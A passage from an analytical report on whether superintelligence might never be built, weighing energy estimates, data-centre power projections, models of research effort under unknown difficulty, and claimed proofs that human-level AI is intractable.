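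The commenters also disagreed about how much energy training requires. One pointed out that a brain uses only about 3 megawatt-hours by the age of 20, so physics can't require more than that to produce an extremely intelligent adult. Another replied that a child starts with a genome that took evolution millions of years and a huge amount of energy to produce. Both are right, but they are talking about different energy requirements. Copying an existing design takes little energy. Writing the genome's roughly 700 megabytes into memory would take about 16 trillionths of a joule at the thermodynamic limit. Finding the design may take an enormous amount of energy.

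### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

A much larger estimate of the energy needed comes from Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They argue that a superintelligence built from today's kind of semiconductor chip would need far more power than any industrial country has. They call their formula the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

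*E*_ASI = *E*_brain × *f* × *G* × *s*.

*E*_brain is the power that one brain uses, which they put at 12 watts.

The factor *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain to do the same work. Stiefel and Coggan assume that equal intelligence requires equally complex computation, whatever the machine is made of, and that clever programming can't reduce that complexity. They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. To estimate *f*, they use the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate mouse brain tissue in biological detail. Its computer used 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons and needed more than eight hours for one second of brain activity. At that rate, simulating a human brain would take 2.7 gigawatts. Stiefel and Coggan put this at 9 × 10^8 times the power the brain uses, then multiply by 30,000 because the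 simulation ran that many times slower than a brain, which gives *f* = 2.7 × 10^13.

*G* is the number of people whose combined thinking the machine has to match. They set it at 8 billion, since human achievements come from groups. *s* is the factor by which the machine must exceed that combined thinking. They set it at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one, and people often compare the gap between superintelligence and humans to the gap between humans and apes.

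Multiplying these numbers gives 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's total output. If the machine only has to beat one person, so that *G* = 1, the result is 9.7 × 10^14 watts. That lower figure is about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States in 2022, which was about 1.2 × 10^12 watts.

Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, not 9 × 10^8, so *f* is about four times too high on Stiefel and Coggan's own inputs. Correcting this error changes little because the totals are so large. The assumption of equal complexity matters much more, as the table shows with other values.

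| Inputs | Power to beat one person | Power to beat 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9.7 × 10^14 watts | 7.8 × 10^24 watts |
| With the division corrected | 2.4 × 10^14 watts | 1.9 × 10^24 watts |
| Same simulation, chips at the Landauer limit | 42 kilowatts | 3.4 × 10^14 watts |
| 10^17 FLOP per second per brain, current chips | 30 kilowatts | 2.4 × 10^14 watts |
| 10^15 FLOP per second per brain, current chips | 300 watts | 2.4 × 10^12 watts |

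The third row is for a simulation that keeps all the biological detail. Scaled up to a human brain, the Blue Brain simulation would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP for each second of thought, and ideal chips could do three times that many each second on the power a few houses use. So if Stiefel and Coggan are right about what intelligence requires, machines built with present chips can't beat one person, but thermodynamics doesn't rule out a machine that could.

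But there is little reason to accept it. The work needed to pull a cart is the same for every engine, but the number of operations needed for a task depends on the method. In Sandberg's example, a person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, during which the brain uses 72,000 joules. A computer needs perhaps 100,000 simple operations. Even at the 25 billionths of a joule per operation that Sandberg gives for the average computer of his day, it would use a few thousandths of a joule, tens of millions of times less than the brain. How efficiently a computer simulates a brain is therefore a poor measure of how efficiently it can do the same task by another method.

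Stiefel and Coggan accept that a less detailed imitation of the brain might use 1,000 times less energy, but say this would only reduce the problem. For the machine that has to beat one person, though, that saving would cut the requirement to 9.7 × 10^11 watts, which is less than the generating capacity of the United States. They also reject success in limited domains as evidence of human-level intelligence. That was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now, when AI systems prove new theorems and rewrite large software projects without simulating neurons in detail.

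The figure of 8 billion people is also more than most definitions require. Most human brains are not working together on any one problem, and much of their activity goes into seeing, moving and keeping the body alive. Bostrom's definition compares a superintelligence with human performance in each domain, not with the combined brain activity of the species. Even DeepMind's stricter test, with 20,000 experts working at ten times normal speed, would need 20 megawatts on current chips, assuming 10^15 FLOP per second per expert. Frontier, which Stiefel and Coggan called the fastest supercomputer at the time, uses 21 megawatts.

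Sandberg was responding to a similar argument by the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who estimated that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Krauss thought that matching the brain's efficiency would take 40 doublings, or 120 years at one doubling every three years. Sandberg replied that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, which would reduce the time to 63 years, and that Krauss's figure implied far more computation than most estimates for the brain. His broader objection, which also applies to Stiefel and Coggan, was that people can get any energy figure they like if they first choose how many operations the brain performs and then calculate the energy from that.

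Stiefel and Coggan do not claim superintelligence is impossible in principle. They doubt that reversible, quantum or optical computing will solve the problem soon, but they think machines built more like living tissue might. Their argument therefore supports "never" only if nobody ever develops a better technology and current technology must copy the brain's complexity.

### Dettmers on the end of hardware progress

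Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, has spent much of his career making AI models run on less hardware. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that chips have almost stopped improving in ways that matter and that AI progress will stall as a result.

He begins with the difficulty of moving data. A chip has to bring numbers from memory to the circuits that combine them. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic much more efficient, but they help less with the movement, so memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. Manufacturers could easily build a chip with ten times the arithmetic capacity, but it would sit idle for lack of data.

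He then argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. For years, graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, improved fast enough to cover this growth, so the cost of progress rose only slowly. Dettmers thinks their performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements that work only once, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and storing numbers in 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expects improvements in how chips work together in racks to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also considers the transformer, the design behind most current AI models, close to the physical optimum. When he wrote, he expected scaling to continue for only one or perhaps two more years.

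In his view, a superintelligence could not escape these limits by improving itself, because it would need the same growing resources as everyone else. It could fill gaps in what AI can do, but this would not lead to runaway growth.

Dettmers defines AGI as able to do everything people do, including physical work, and he expects robots to have limited effects because data from the physical world are expensive to collect. Someone could agree with him about robots and still expect a system that far outthinks every human. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence concerns cognitive performance, so a machine that designed better factories than any engineer but could not fold laundry might still meet it. Superintelligence could also arrive slowly, through decades of ordinary research, without runaway self-improvement.

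Dettmers does think AI is useful. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and that a model had written over 95% of his essay from his spoken notes.

The most direct reply came from Dan Fu of the AI company Together AI in the essay *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, which the company's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. Fu argues that large training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and that the share is often below 10% when a finished model answers questions. Better software could recover some of this unused capacity. He also points out that the models then in use had been trained on older hardware, so the effects of the newest and largest clusters of chips were still to come.

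In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed memory movement, while Fu stressed unused capacity. These may be partly the same problem. If chips stand idle because data can't reach them fast enough, software can recover only part of the unused 80%. Even full use of the arithmetic would give only a one-time fivefold speedup in training. Fu's reply gives good reasons to expect further progress for some years, but it doesn't refute the claim that hardware gains will eventually end.

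Chip efficiency figures partly support Dettmers. About a decade ago, Sandberg estimated that a GPU used about a billionth of a joule per operation, or 10^9 FLOP per joule. Forethought's figure for 2025 is 10,000 times higher, but part of that gain came from switching to less precise numbers. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number shrinks to a single bit. But Epoch AI's estimate leaves room for a further 200-fold gain with the present kind of chip, which contradicts Dettmers's claim that GPUs can't improve in any meaningful way.

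Forethought's estimate counts only arithmetic, but Dettmers's point about memory also matters here, because a chip could come close to the Landauer limit for arithmetic and still waste most of its energy moving data. The brain has to move information too, and it runs on 20 watts with memory and processing closely mixed. The energy needed to move data is therefore a problem for current chip designs, and no law makes it keep every machine below the human level.

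Dettmers argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support larger brains in both herself and her child. Even if this is true, it limits what evolution could do with a human body, and a data centre can draw millions of times more power than a body can.

In an earlier argument, from 2015, Dettmers estimated that matching the brain's computing power would take at least 10^21 FLOP per second and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. His calculation multiplied the number of synapses by the number of branches on each neuron, as if every synapse needed a separate calculation with every branch. But most synapses are not on most branches, so a simulation could process each synapse, add up the results for each branch and pass on only the totals. He also multiplied by 25 to account for the recent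 history of synapses and branches, but a program could store that history in a few running values. Since most synapses are also inactive at any moment, these changes together cut the estimate by a factor of about 50,000. This removes the reason for treating 10^21 as a minimum, though it doesn't establish the right number.

AI progress has not stalled in the year since the 2025 essay. Dettmers allowed for up to two more years of scaling, so this doesn't yet refute his forecast, but it is evidence against the idea that progress was already near its end.

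### Data centres in 2026

Suppose that Dettmers is right and chips never get beyond 10^13 FLOP per joule. Apart from better software, the only way to get more computation would then be to use more electricity. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) findings reported in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In the Stated Policies Scenario of its World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, the IEA expects this to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

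Three quarters of the increase is about 44 gigawatts. If chips used all of it at 20% of their full speed, they would perform about 9 × 10^22 FLOP per second. This equals 90 million brains at 10^15 FLOP per second each, 900,000 at 10^17, or about 90 at 10^21. Cooling and other equipment would take a share of the power, but even if hardware stopped improving today, the electricity expected within four years would still run many human brains' worth of computation, unless the highest estimates for the brain are correct.

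Training also fits within this supply. A run of 10^29 FLOP, the figure Forethought assumed for GPT-6, would take about 3 terawatt-hours on chips running at full speed. At 20% of full speed, it could take up to 14 terawatt-hours, about 3% of the electricity data centres used in 2025.

Stiefel and Coggan calculate that an AI would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts to beat a single person, more than 8,000 times the power that the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. If their estimate were right about present technology, no plausible expansion of the electricity supply this century would be enough.

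The IEA expects delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth. These can delay AI progress for years and make it more expensive. But people can build power lines and factories, so such shortages are a reason to expect superintelligence later rather than never.

Heat could set a more lasting limit. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades will be the Earth's ability to get rid of waste heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Solar and wind power mostly redirect energy that would have warmed the planet anyway, but nuclear power and fossil fuels add new heat. Zhu and Zhu fear that too much waste heat could cause a sudden ecological collapse, but they do not give a threshold.

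The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and the radiation from a warm body grows with the fourth power of its temperature. Waste heat equal to 1% of that sunlight would therefore raise the Earth's temperature by about a quarter of 1%, or roughly 0.7 °C, before any feedbacks. That 1% is 1.2 × 10^15 watts, about 10,000 times the average power the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. It could run the equivalent of 12 trillion human brains on current chips, assuming 10^15 FLOP per second for each brain. Waste heat could limit how many superintelligences the Earth can hold, or how large they grow, but it would not prevent the first one.

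### What would make energy a permanent barrier

Thermodynamics adds almost nothing to the chance that superintelligence is impossible. Chips could become millions of times more energy-efficient before reaching the Landauer limit, and the brain achieves human-level intelligence within that limit.

Energy could still make superintelligence unreachable, but only if several conditions held together. Superintelligence would have to need more than about 10^24 FLOP per second, which is what all the data centres in the IEA's 2030 projection could supply to one system if they ran today's chips at full speed. That is a thousand times the level that Carlsmith thought a single brain was very unlikely to exceed. Chips, software and the power supply would also have to stop improving before they made such a system possible. Each condition is conceivable, but a forecaster would need a separate reason to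 expect each one.

The energy needed to find a design could be a bigger obstacle than the energy to run it. Suppose researchers had to try so many designs that the search took 10^40 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP per second, the search would take about 300 million years. On chips at the Landauer limit with the same power supply, it would take about 90 years.

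## How hard the search might be when nobody knows the difficulty

Nobody knows how much research it would take to find a working design for a superintelligence, and any estimate could be wrong by a factor of a million. A few simple models turn this uncertainty into probabilities. If the total amount of research is limited, they also give a probability that the search never succeeds.

### An unknown threshold

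In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model for problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten. His examples included building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture, and producing a machine superintelligence. Giving every child a laptop is also a huge undertaking, but a planner could estimate its cost fairly well because it repeats one familiar task many times. A research problem needs solving only once, and it may be too unlike earlier problems to compare with them.

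In the model, each problem has a difficulty threshold *D*. The problem is solved completely once total effort reaches *D*, and until then the effort achieves nothing. Effort could be measured in researcher-years, money or computation.

The next step is to decide how likely each value of *D* is. Treating every amount from 1 to 10 billion units as equally likely may look neutral, but it puts 90% of the probability above 1 billion. That amounts to confidence that the problem is extremely hard. Cotton-Barratt instead spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that *D* is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If *x* is the least effort that could plausibly solve the problem and *y* is the most, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* is

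log(*z*/*x*)/log(*y*/*x*).

This is the share of the orders of magnitude between *x* and *y* that the search has covered. Doubling the effort from *z* to 2*z* adds

[log(2*z*/*x*) − log(*z*/*x*)]/log(*y*/*x*) = log 2/log(*y*/*x*).

The *z* cancels, so every doubling of effort adds the same chance of success. With *x* = 1 and *y* = 10^10, each doubling adds about 3 percentage points, whether it goes from 1 unit to 2 or from 1 billion to 2 billion. But the later doubling takes a billion times as much effort, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

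Cotton-Barratt offers the flat distribution as a rough approximation. He expects a careful person's beliefs about the difficulty to form a smooth hump on a logarithmic scale, and in his example the flat distribution is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. It is less accurate when people know something about the limits. A project that includes 1,000 units of routine work can't have a difficulty below 1,000. If a slow method would certainly succeed after 100,000 units, the difficulty can't be more than 100,000, and a lot of the probability falls at exactly that figure.

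### The Pareto model

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, had already proposed a Pareto distribution, a long-tailed curve under which a wait can last almost any length of time but always ends. One of their arguments uses dimensional analysis, which works out what form a formula can take if it must not depend on the choice of units. Suppose researchers have spent an amount of effort θ without success and have no idea what scale of effort the problem needs. The chance that the problem is still unsolved after that effort doubles should then be the same for every θ, since otherwise some particular amount of effort would be special. The same reasoning applies to every other multiple of θ, and only a power law fits them all. The chance that the difficulty exceeds *z* is therefore (θ/*z*)^α, with the shape parameter α left unknown.

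They also derive the curve from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success from the record of past trials alone. Suppose each unit of effort has the same unknown chance of success, and every rate λ looked equally plausible at the start. After effort θ without success, the probability of each rate is proportional to e^(−λθ), because high rates would probably have produced a success by now. Averaged over all the rates, the chance of still having no success by total effort *z* is θ/*z*, which is the Pareto formula with α = 1.

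Their third argument uses stable distributions, which are the shapes that sums of many independent, highly variable quantities approach. All of them except the normal curve have power-law tails.

Fallenstein and Mennen applied the curve to the time when people will have a clear idea of how much work remains, which they compare to a plane starting to taxi towards the runway. Applying it to the arrival of AGI itself would be awkward because the Pareto model always gives some chance of success in the next minute, and researchers can often see that they are not that close.

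According to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), which announced Fallenstein and Mennen's work, the Pareto curve calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed curve with the same median. The 1/*t* forecast from the earlier table, a Pareto curve with a median of 20 years, gives a 20% chance of arrival within 5 years and a 17% chance of a wait beyond 100. A normal curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 8 years gives about a 3% chance of arrival within 5 years and practically no chance of a wait beyond 100. The late part of the curve is relevant to "never", although Fallenstein and Mennen were concerned with the early part.

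Cotton-Barratt points out that a Pareto distribution assumes the problem is solvable, although "some problems will turn out to be impossible". His own model also assumes this. In the comments on the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a repost of his essay, a reader asked how long someone should practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before expecting it to work. Cotton-Barratt replied that the model gives the chance of success if the task is possible, and that anyone who doubts it is possible should multiply that chance by the probability that it is.

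In the Pareto model, a solvable problem can stay unsolved forever only if total effort has a limit. After total effort *z* without success, each extra unit has an α/*z* chance of succeeding. If total effort grows by a fixed percentage *g* each year, a year adds *gz* units, so the yearly chance of success stays at about α*g*. If yearly effort stays constant, the yearly chance falls as 1/*t*, which is slow enough that success is still certain eventually.

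### What a limit on effort implies

The following extension of Cotton-Barratt's model to "never" is this report's own calculation. Let *q* be the probability that superintelligence is solvable at all, and let *Z* be the most effort that anyone will ever spend on it. *Z* could be finite because resources run out, or because development stops for good. If *Z* lies between *x* and *y*, then

P(never) = 1 − *q* × log(*Z*/*x*)/log(*y*/*x*).

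If we count all the effort so far as one unit, then *x* = 1, because that effort has not produced a superintelligence. Suppose the hardest plausible case needs *y* = 10^10 units and total effort will eventually reach *Z* = 10^7. The search will then cover 7 of the 10 orders of magnitude between *x* and *y*. With *q* = 0.9, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, and the probability that superintelligence never arrives is 37%.

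Of these 37 percentage points, 10 come from the chance that superintelligence is impossible. The other 27 come from the chance that it is solvable but unreachable because the threshold lies above 10^7 (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27). If *Z* is low only because people choose to stop, some of those 27 points belong to the "unbuilt" case instead.

The table keeps *q* at 0.9 and varies the other two assumptions.

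| Hardest plausible case (*y*) | *Z* = 10^3 | *Z* = 10^5 | *Z* = 10^7 | *Z* = 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 46% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10^7 | 61% | 36% | 10% | 10% |
| 10^10 | 73% | 55% | 37% | 10% |
| 10^15 | 82% | 70% | 58% | 40% |
| 10^30 | 91% | 85% | 79% | 70% |

The answer ranges from 10% to 91%, so the 37% is an illustration and not an estimate. Within a reasonable range, *q* matters less. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the 37% to 44%. Davidson set his weight on impossibility by intuition, and it was no higher than 20% even in his low-end forecast.

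The least certain input is *y*. As *y* grows without limit, the probability of never approaches 100%, whatever the other inputs are. Someone could therefore reach near-certainty of "never" just by refusing to rule out any level of difficulty, which is a poor reason for certainty. Ignorance of the difficulty doesn't settle *y* either. Cotton-Barratt suggests counting people as ignorant of a problem's difficulty if they give no tenfold range more than a 30% chance. An even spread over three and a half orders of magnitude meets that test, and so does one over thirty. With the narrower spread, about 3,000 times the effort so far would be enough for the hardest plausible case. A defensible upper limit has to come from other evidence, such as a slow method that is known to work.

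*Z* depends on what counts as effort. Suppose all AI research so far equals ten years of work at today's rate. Reaching ten million times that total would take about 100 million years at a constant rate. If research grew by 4% a year, which Davidson assumed for the number of AI researchers after 2036, it would take almost 400 years. By then the yearly effort would be about four million times today's, far more than human researchers could supply. So a *Z* of 10^7 is plausible only if machines do most of the research.

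If effort means computation, *Z* could be much larger. Forethought's estimates leave room for about 11 more orders of magnitude of computation on Earth from more and better chips, even without better software. If all of that went into the search, it would cover the whole range when *y* = 10^10, leaving only the 10% chance of impossibility. With *y* = 10^30, the probability of never would still be 67%.

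Davidson's 2021 forecast shows that this choice also matters for near-term dates. He counted percentage increases in effort because he did not know what order of magnitude AGI would require. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he measured effort in calendar years, 8% in researcher-years and 15% in the computation used for the largest AI systems. Researcher numbers and computation were growing quickly, so he expected both measures to increase by a much larger percentage by 2036 than calendar time would.

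The probability of never also depends on the shape of the curve. A Pareto model with α = 1/ln(10^10), or about 0.043, gives the same chance of success from the next small amount of effort as the worked example. Both models give the next doubling about a 3% chance of success if the problem is solvable. But with the same *q* and *Z*, the Pareto model puts the probability of never at 55% instead of 37%. Cotton-Barratt's model has a maximum difficulty, so each failed doubling leaves fewer possibilities and makes success in the next one more likely, while the Pareto model has no maximum and its chances don't improve. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the next few years of research and still differ by 18 percentage points on "never".

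### A bad approach or a hard problem

These models treat all effort as interchangeable, but a thousand years of work on a hopeless method achieves nothing. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a searcher who must choose between approaches. Wu, an economist at Microsoft Research, gives AGI as an example, because a computer scientist may not know which design to use or at what scale general intelligence would appear.

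The searcher can come up with a new approach at any time, at a fixed cost. Each approach is either valid or flawed. Only effort on a valid approach can succeed, and it does so at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. The searcher can't observe whether an approach is valid or whether the problem is hard, so a failure could mean either a flawed approach or a hard problem.

If the searcher knows the difficulty, the best strategy is to work on one approach for a limited time, then drop it for good and start another. But if the difficulty is unknown, the searcher does better by returning to old ideas. In one of Wu's examples, 75% of approaches are valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach succeeds twice as fast if the problem is easy. The best strategy is to spend 1.06 units of time on the first approach and then 1.06 on a second. If neither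 succeeds, the searcher divides the next 0.13 units between them before starting a third.

Bayes' rule explains why the searcher returns to earlier approaches. After the first approach is tried without success, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 60%, and the chance that the approach is valid falls from 75% to 41%. After a second approach is also tried without success, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69%. The chance that the first approach is valid rises slightly, to 43%, because a hard problem would explain why it hasn't worked yet. Work on it is still expected to succeed at a lower rate than before. But the prospects for a new approach have also worsened, and starting one takes resources, so the searcher does a little more work on the existing approaches before each new one.

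Neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems, spent long periods out of favour before coming back. The failure of an approach may therefore be weaker evidence for "never" than it seems at the time.

Whether the searcher ever stops looking for new ideas depends on what "hard" means. If a hard problem is only slow to solve, the searcher never stops, even if the problem would not have been worth starting had the searcher known it was hard. After enough unsuccessful work on the existing approaches, the most likely explanation is that they are all flawed. The searcher learns nothing about the difficulty from working on flawed approaches, so their belief about it drifts back towards their starting belief, which made a new approach worth trying.

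If "hard" means impossible, the searcher stops creating new approaches after a finite number, which can leave a solvable problem unsolved. Suppose the searcher creates only ten approaches, and each has a 10% chance of being valid if the problem is solvable. The chance that all ten are flawed even though the problem is solvable is 0.9^10, or about 35%. People who suspect that superintelligence is impossible could therefore make "never" come true by stopping too soon, even if each decision to stop was reasonable.

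That result applies to a single searcher with one set of beliefs. AI research has many competing teams, and some will keep trying ideas that others have given up on. Wu also finds that a searcher who bears the whole cost of new approaches but receives only part of the reward tries too few of them. Large budgets may therefore explore less than *Z* suggests if most of the money goes to the same method.

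### One threshold or many steps

The main objection to the threshold model is that superintelligence may take many steps rather than one, with each step producing a more capable system that people can test and use. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts two scenarios. In one, early AI systems speed up research a little and later ones speed it up a lot. In the other, a single insight takes AI from far below the human level to or beyond it. The threshold model fits the second scenario much better, but AI has so far looked more like the first, since systems short of superintelligence are already useful in research. Cotton-Barratt agreed with a commenter that a model with only success and failure is not always a good one.

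In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt considered a field with many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude. One of his examples has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. If researchers solve them in order of difficulty, they finish about 49 after 200 units of effort, 62 after 400, 76 after 800 and 90 after 1,600. Each doubling of effort adds a roughly constant amount of observable progress, whereas in the single-threshold model it adds a constant chance of success. This assumes that hard problems are not systematically more valuable than easy ones and that no single discovery outweighs all the others. If one does, he recommends using the single-threshold model.

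Observable progress lowers the probability of never only if people can also estimate roughly how far there is to go, which replaces some of their ignorance about *D*. Suppose each tenfold increase in effort raises AI by one level on some scale. If superintelligence is between 2 and 5 levels away, the search needs between 10^2 and 10^5 units. With *Z* = 10^7 and *q* = 0.9, the probability of never then falls from 37% to 10%, which is the probability that superintelligence is impossible. But if superintelligence is between 5 and 12 levels away, with every distance in that range equally likely, the probability of never rises to 74%.

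Requiring several breakthroughs can also make failure more likely. Suppose superintelligence needs three, each with a threshold spread evenly on a log scale between 1 and 10^10. An effort of 10^7 on each has a 70% chance of achieving any one of them, but only a 34% chance of achieving all three if their difficulties are independent. With *q* = 0.9, the probability of never is then 69%. If the difficulties are perfectly correlated, it is 37%, the same as for a single breakthrough. Davidson likewise found that requiring several achievements lowers the chance of AGI in the early decades of research. His estimate for 2036 hardly changed, because the model did not specify how many of those achievements researchers had already completed by 2020.

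Each completed step makes superintelligence more likely. Once two of the three breakthroughs have happened, only the last threshold matters, and the probability of never falls back to 37% if the effort on that step still has seven orders of magnitude to go. But Cotton-Barratt warns that one part of a problem may carry essentially all of its difficulty, so progress on the others may hardly help. If superintelligence depends on one such part, AI could improve at everything else for decades while the threshold for that part remains as uncertain as it was at the start.

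## Whether finding intelligence is intractable, and what evolution shows

The probability that superintelligence never arrives depends heavily on how hard a forecaster thinks building it could be, and ignorance alone can't set an upper limit on that difficulty. Some researchers believe they have proved that no feasible amount of work could produce even human-level AI. The main evidence against this is evolution, which produced human minds without planning, so at least one very slow method has worked once.

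### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues make the most precise claim of intractability. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by collecting examples of what people do in different situations and using machine learning to find a program that does much the same. To make the job easy, they assume that the examples contain no errors, that a suitable program is certain to exist, and that Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

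Each situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so *n* measures how complex the situation is. Out of all possible behaviours *B*, only a smaller set *B*_s counts as human-like in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed length *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*_s] ≥ |*B*_s|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the chance that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. On the right, |*B*_s|/|*B*| is the chance that a random guess would be human-like, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, as long as it shrinks no faster than some power of *n*, such as 1/*n*². Ingenia needs to succeed only with some probability, which may shrink in the same way. If each situation takes 1,000 bits to describe and only one of two possible responses is human-like, a program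 that picks that response 50.0001% of the time could pass.

According to the Ingenia theorem, even this is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*³. For an intractable problem, the time grows faster than any such power, often exponentially. At *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2^*n* is about 10^30.

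The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives random examples, each consisting of a string of *n* bits and a label of 0 or 1, and must decide which of two cases holds: either some fast program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Although the two cases are very different, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

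Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and then test the resulting program on new examples. If a perfect program exists, a few runs should produce a program that beats guessing, whereas if no good program exists, every program the method produces will fail the test. Testing is quick, since detecting a margin of 1% takes on the order of 10,000 examples. A fast learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no such learning method exists.

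Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole. They mainly argue against the belief that AGI is inevitable and close. A follow-up article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes the stronger prediction that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI, which for practical purposes means never.

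### The gap between the theorem and human behaviour

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, explains what is wrong with the argument. The proof works only if Ingenia's examples can come from any distribution that a computer can generate quickly. But human behaviour is one particular distribution, with a great deal of structure that a learner can exploit. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but their conclusion requires a proof that every fast method fails on human behaviour.

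A problem can be hard in general but easy in particular cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, but if the cities all lie along one straight road, the answer is obvious.

The proof uses no facts about people. Guerzhoy points out that one could therefore replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and conclude that no computer can feasibly learn to classify them. Neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would imply that learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale is intractable, though that task is trivial.

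Some distributions are unlearnable. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output, and a learner can't predict labels produced in this way. One way to repair the proof would be to find something similarly unlearnable in human behaviour. People can carry out complicated procedures, such as ciphers, with pen and paper. But Guerzhoy notes that if the data include the intermediate steps, learning may become easier. If the data leave out a secret key, the learner will fail, but so would any human without the key, so the failure has little to do with intelligence.

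According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested it matters that the proof covers only distributions that a fast process can generate. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction still allows any number of distributions that don't resemble human behaviour. The 2026 article repeats the original conclusion without discussing Guerzhoy's objection.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable. Some learning methods suit a problem so well that they succeed where a general search would fail. Convolutional networks, which look for the same patterns in every part of an image, succeeded this way with photographs. Perhaps nobody will ever find methods equally suited to general intelligence, but no theorem implies that they won't.

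The theorem also covers only Ingenia's task of reproducing what people do, whereas a superintelligence has to be good at solving problems. An AI system can train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs or working code, and end up behaving quite unlike a person. Even a correct proof that no machine can learn to imitate people would not rule out this approach.

### Whether minds are too complex to model

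In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible. Their argument, part of which concerns non-ergodic systems, is that building AGI would require software that emulates the human mind, and that emulating a system requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour. They say that no such model is possible for a complex system, and that the human brain and body form one.

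The premise that AGI must emulate a human mind is doubtful. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without modelling how any grandmaster thinks. Landgrebe and Smith would say that chess, unlike the world, has fixed rules. That difference may mean that general intelligence needs much more flexible methods, but it doesn't mean that those methods must copy human ones.

The premise about prediction confuses predicting exactly what a system will do with producing the same kind of behavior. Meteorologists can't predict the weather on a particular day two months from now because small errors grow too quickly, but their models can run for years and keep producing storms and fronts that behave much like real ones. Similarly, an artificial mind would have to respond sensibly to new situations, but it wouldn't have to predict what any actual person would do next.

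It is more plausible that nobody can write down an adequate model of a complex system. But nobody has written down equations that capture English, and language models trained on text still write it fluently. Landgrebe and Smith expect such models to fail when conditions change. Researchers can measure how often that happens, and no measurement so far shows that the failures will always be too frequent.

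### What a sound proof would have to establish

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts doubts about language models by the kind of limit they involve. The table gives an example of each kind, and the last column adds what a successful proof would rule out.

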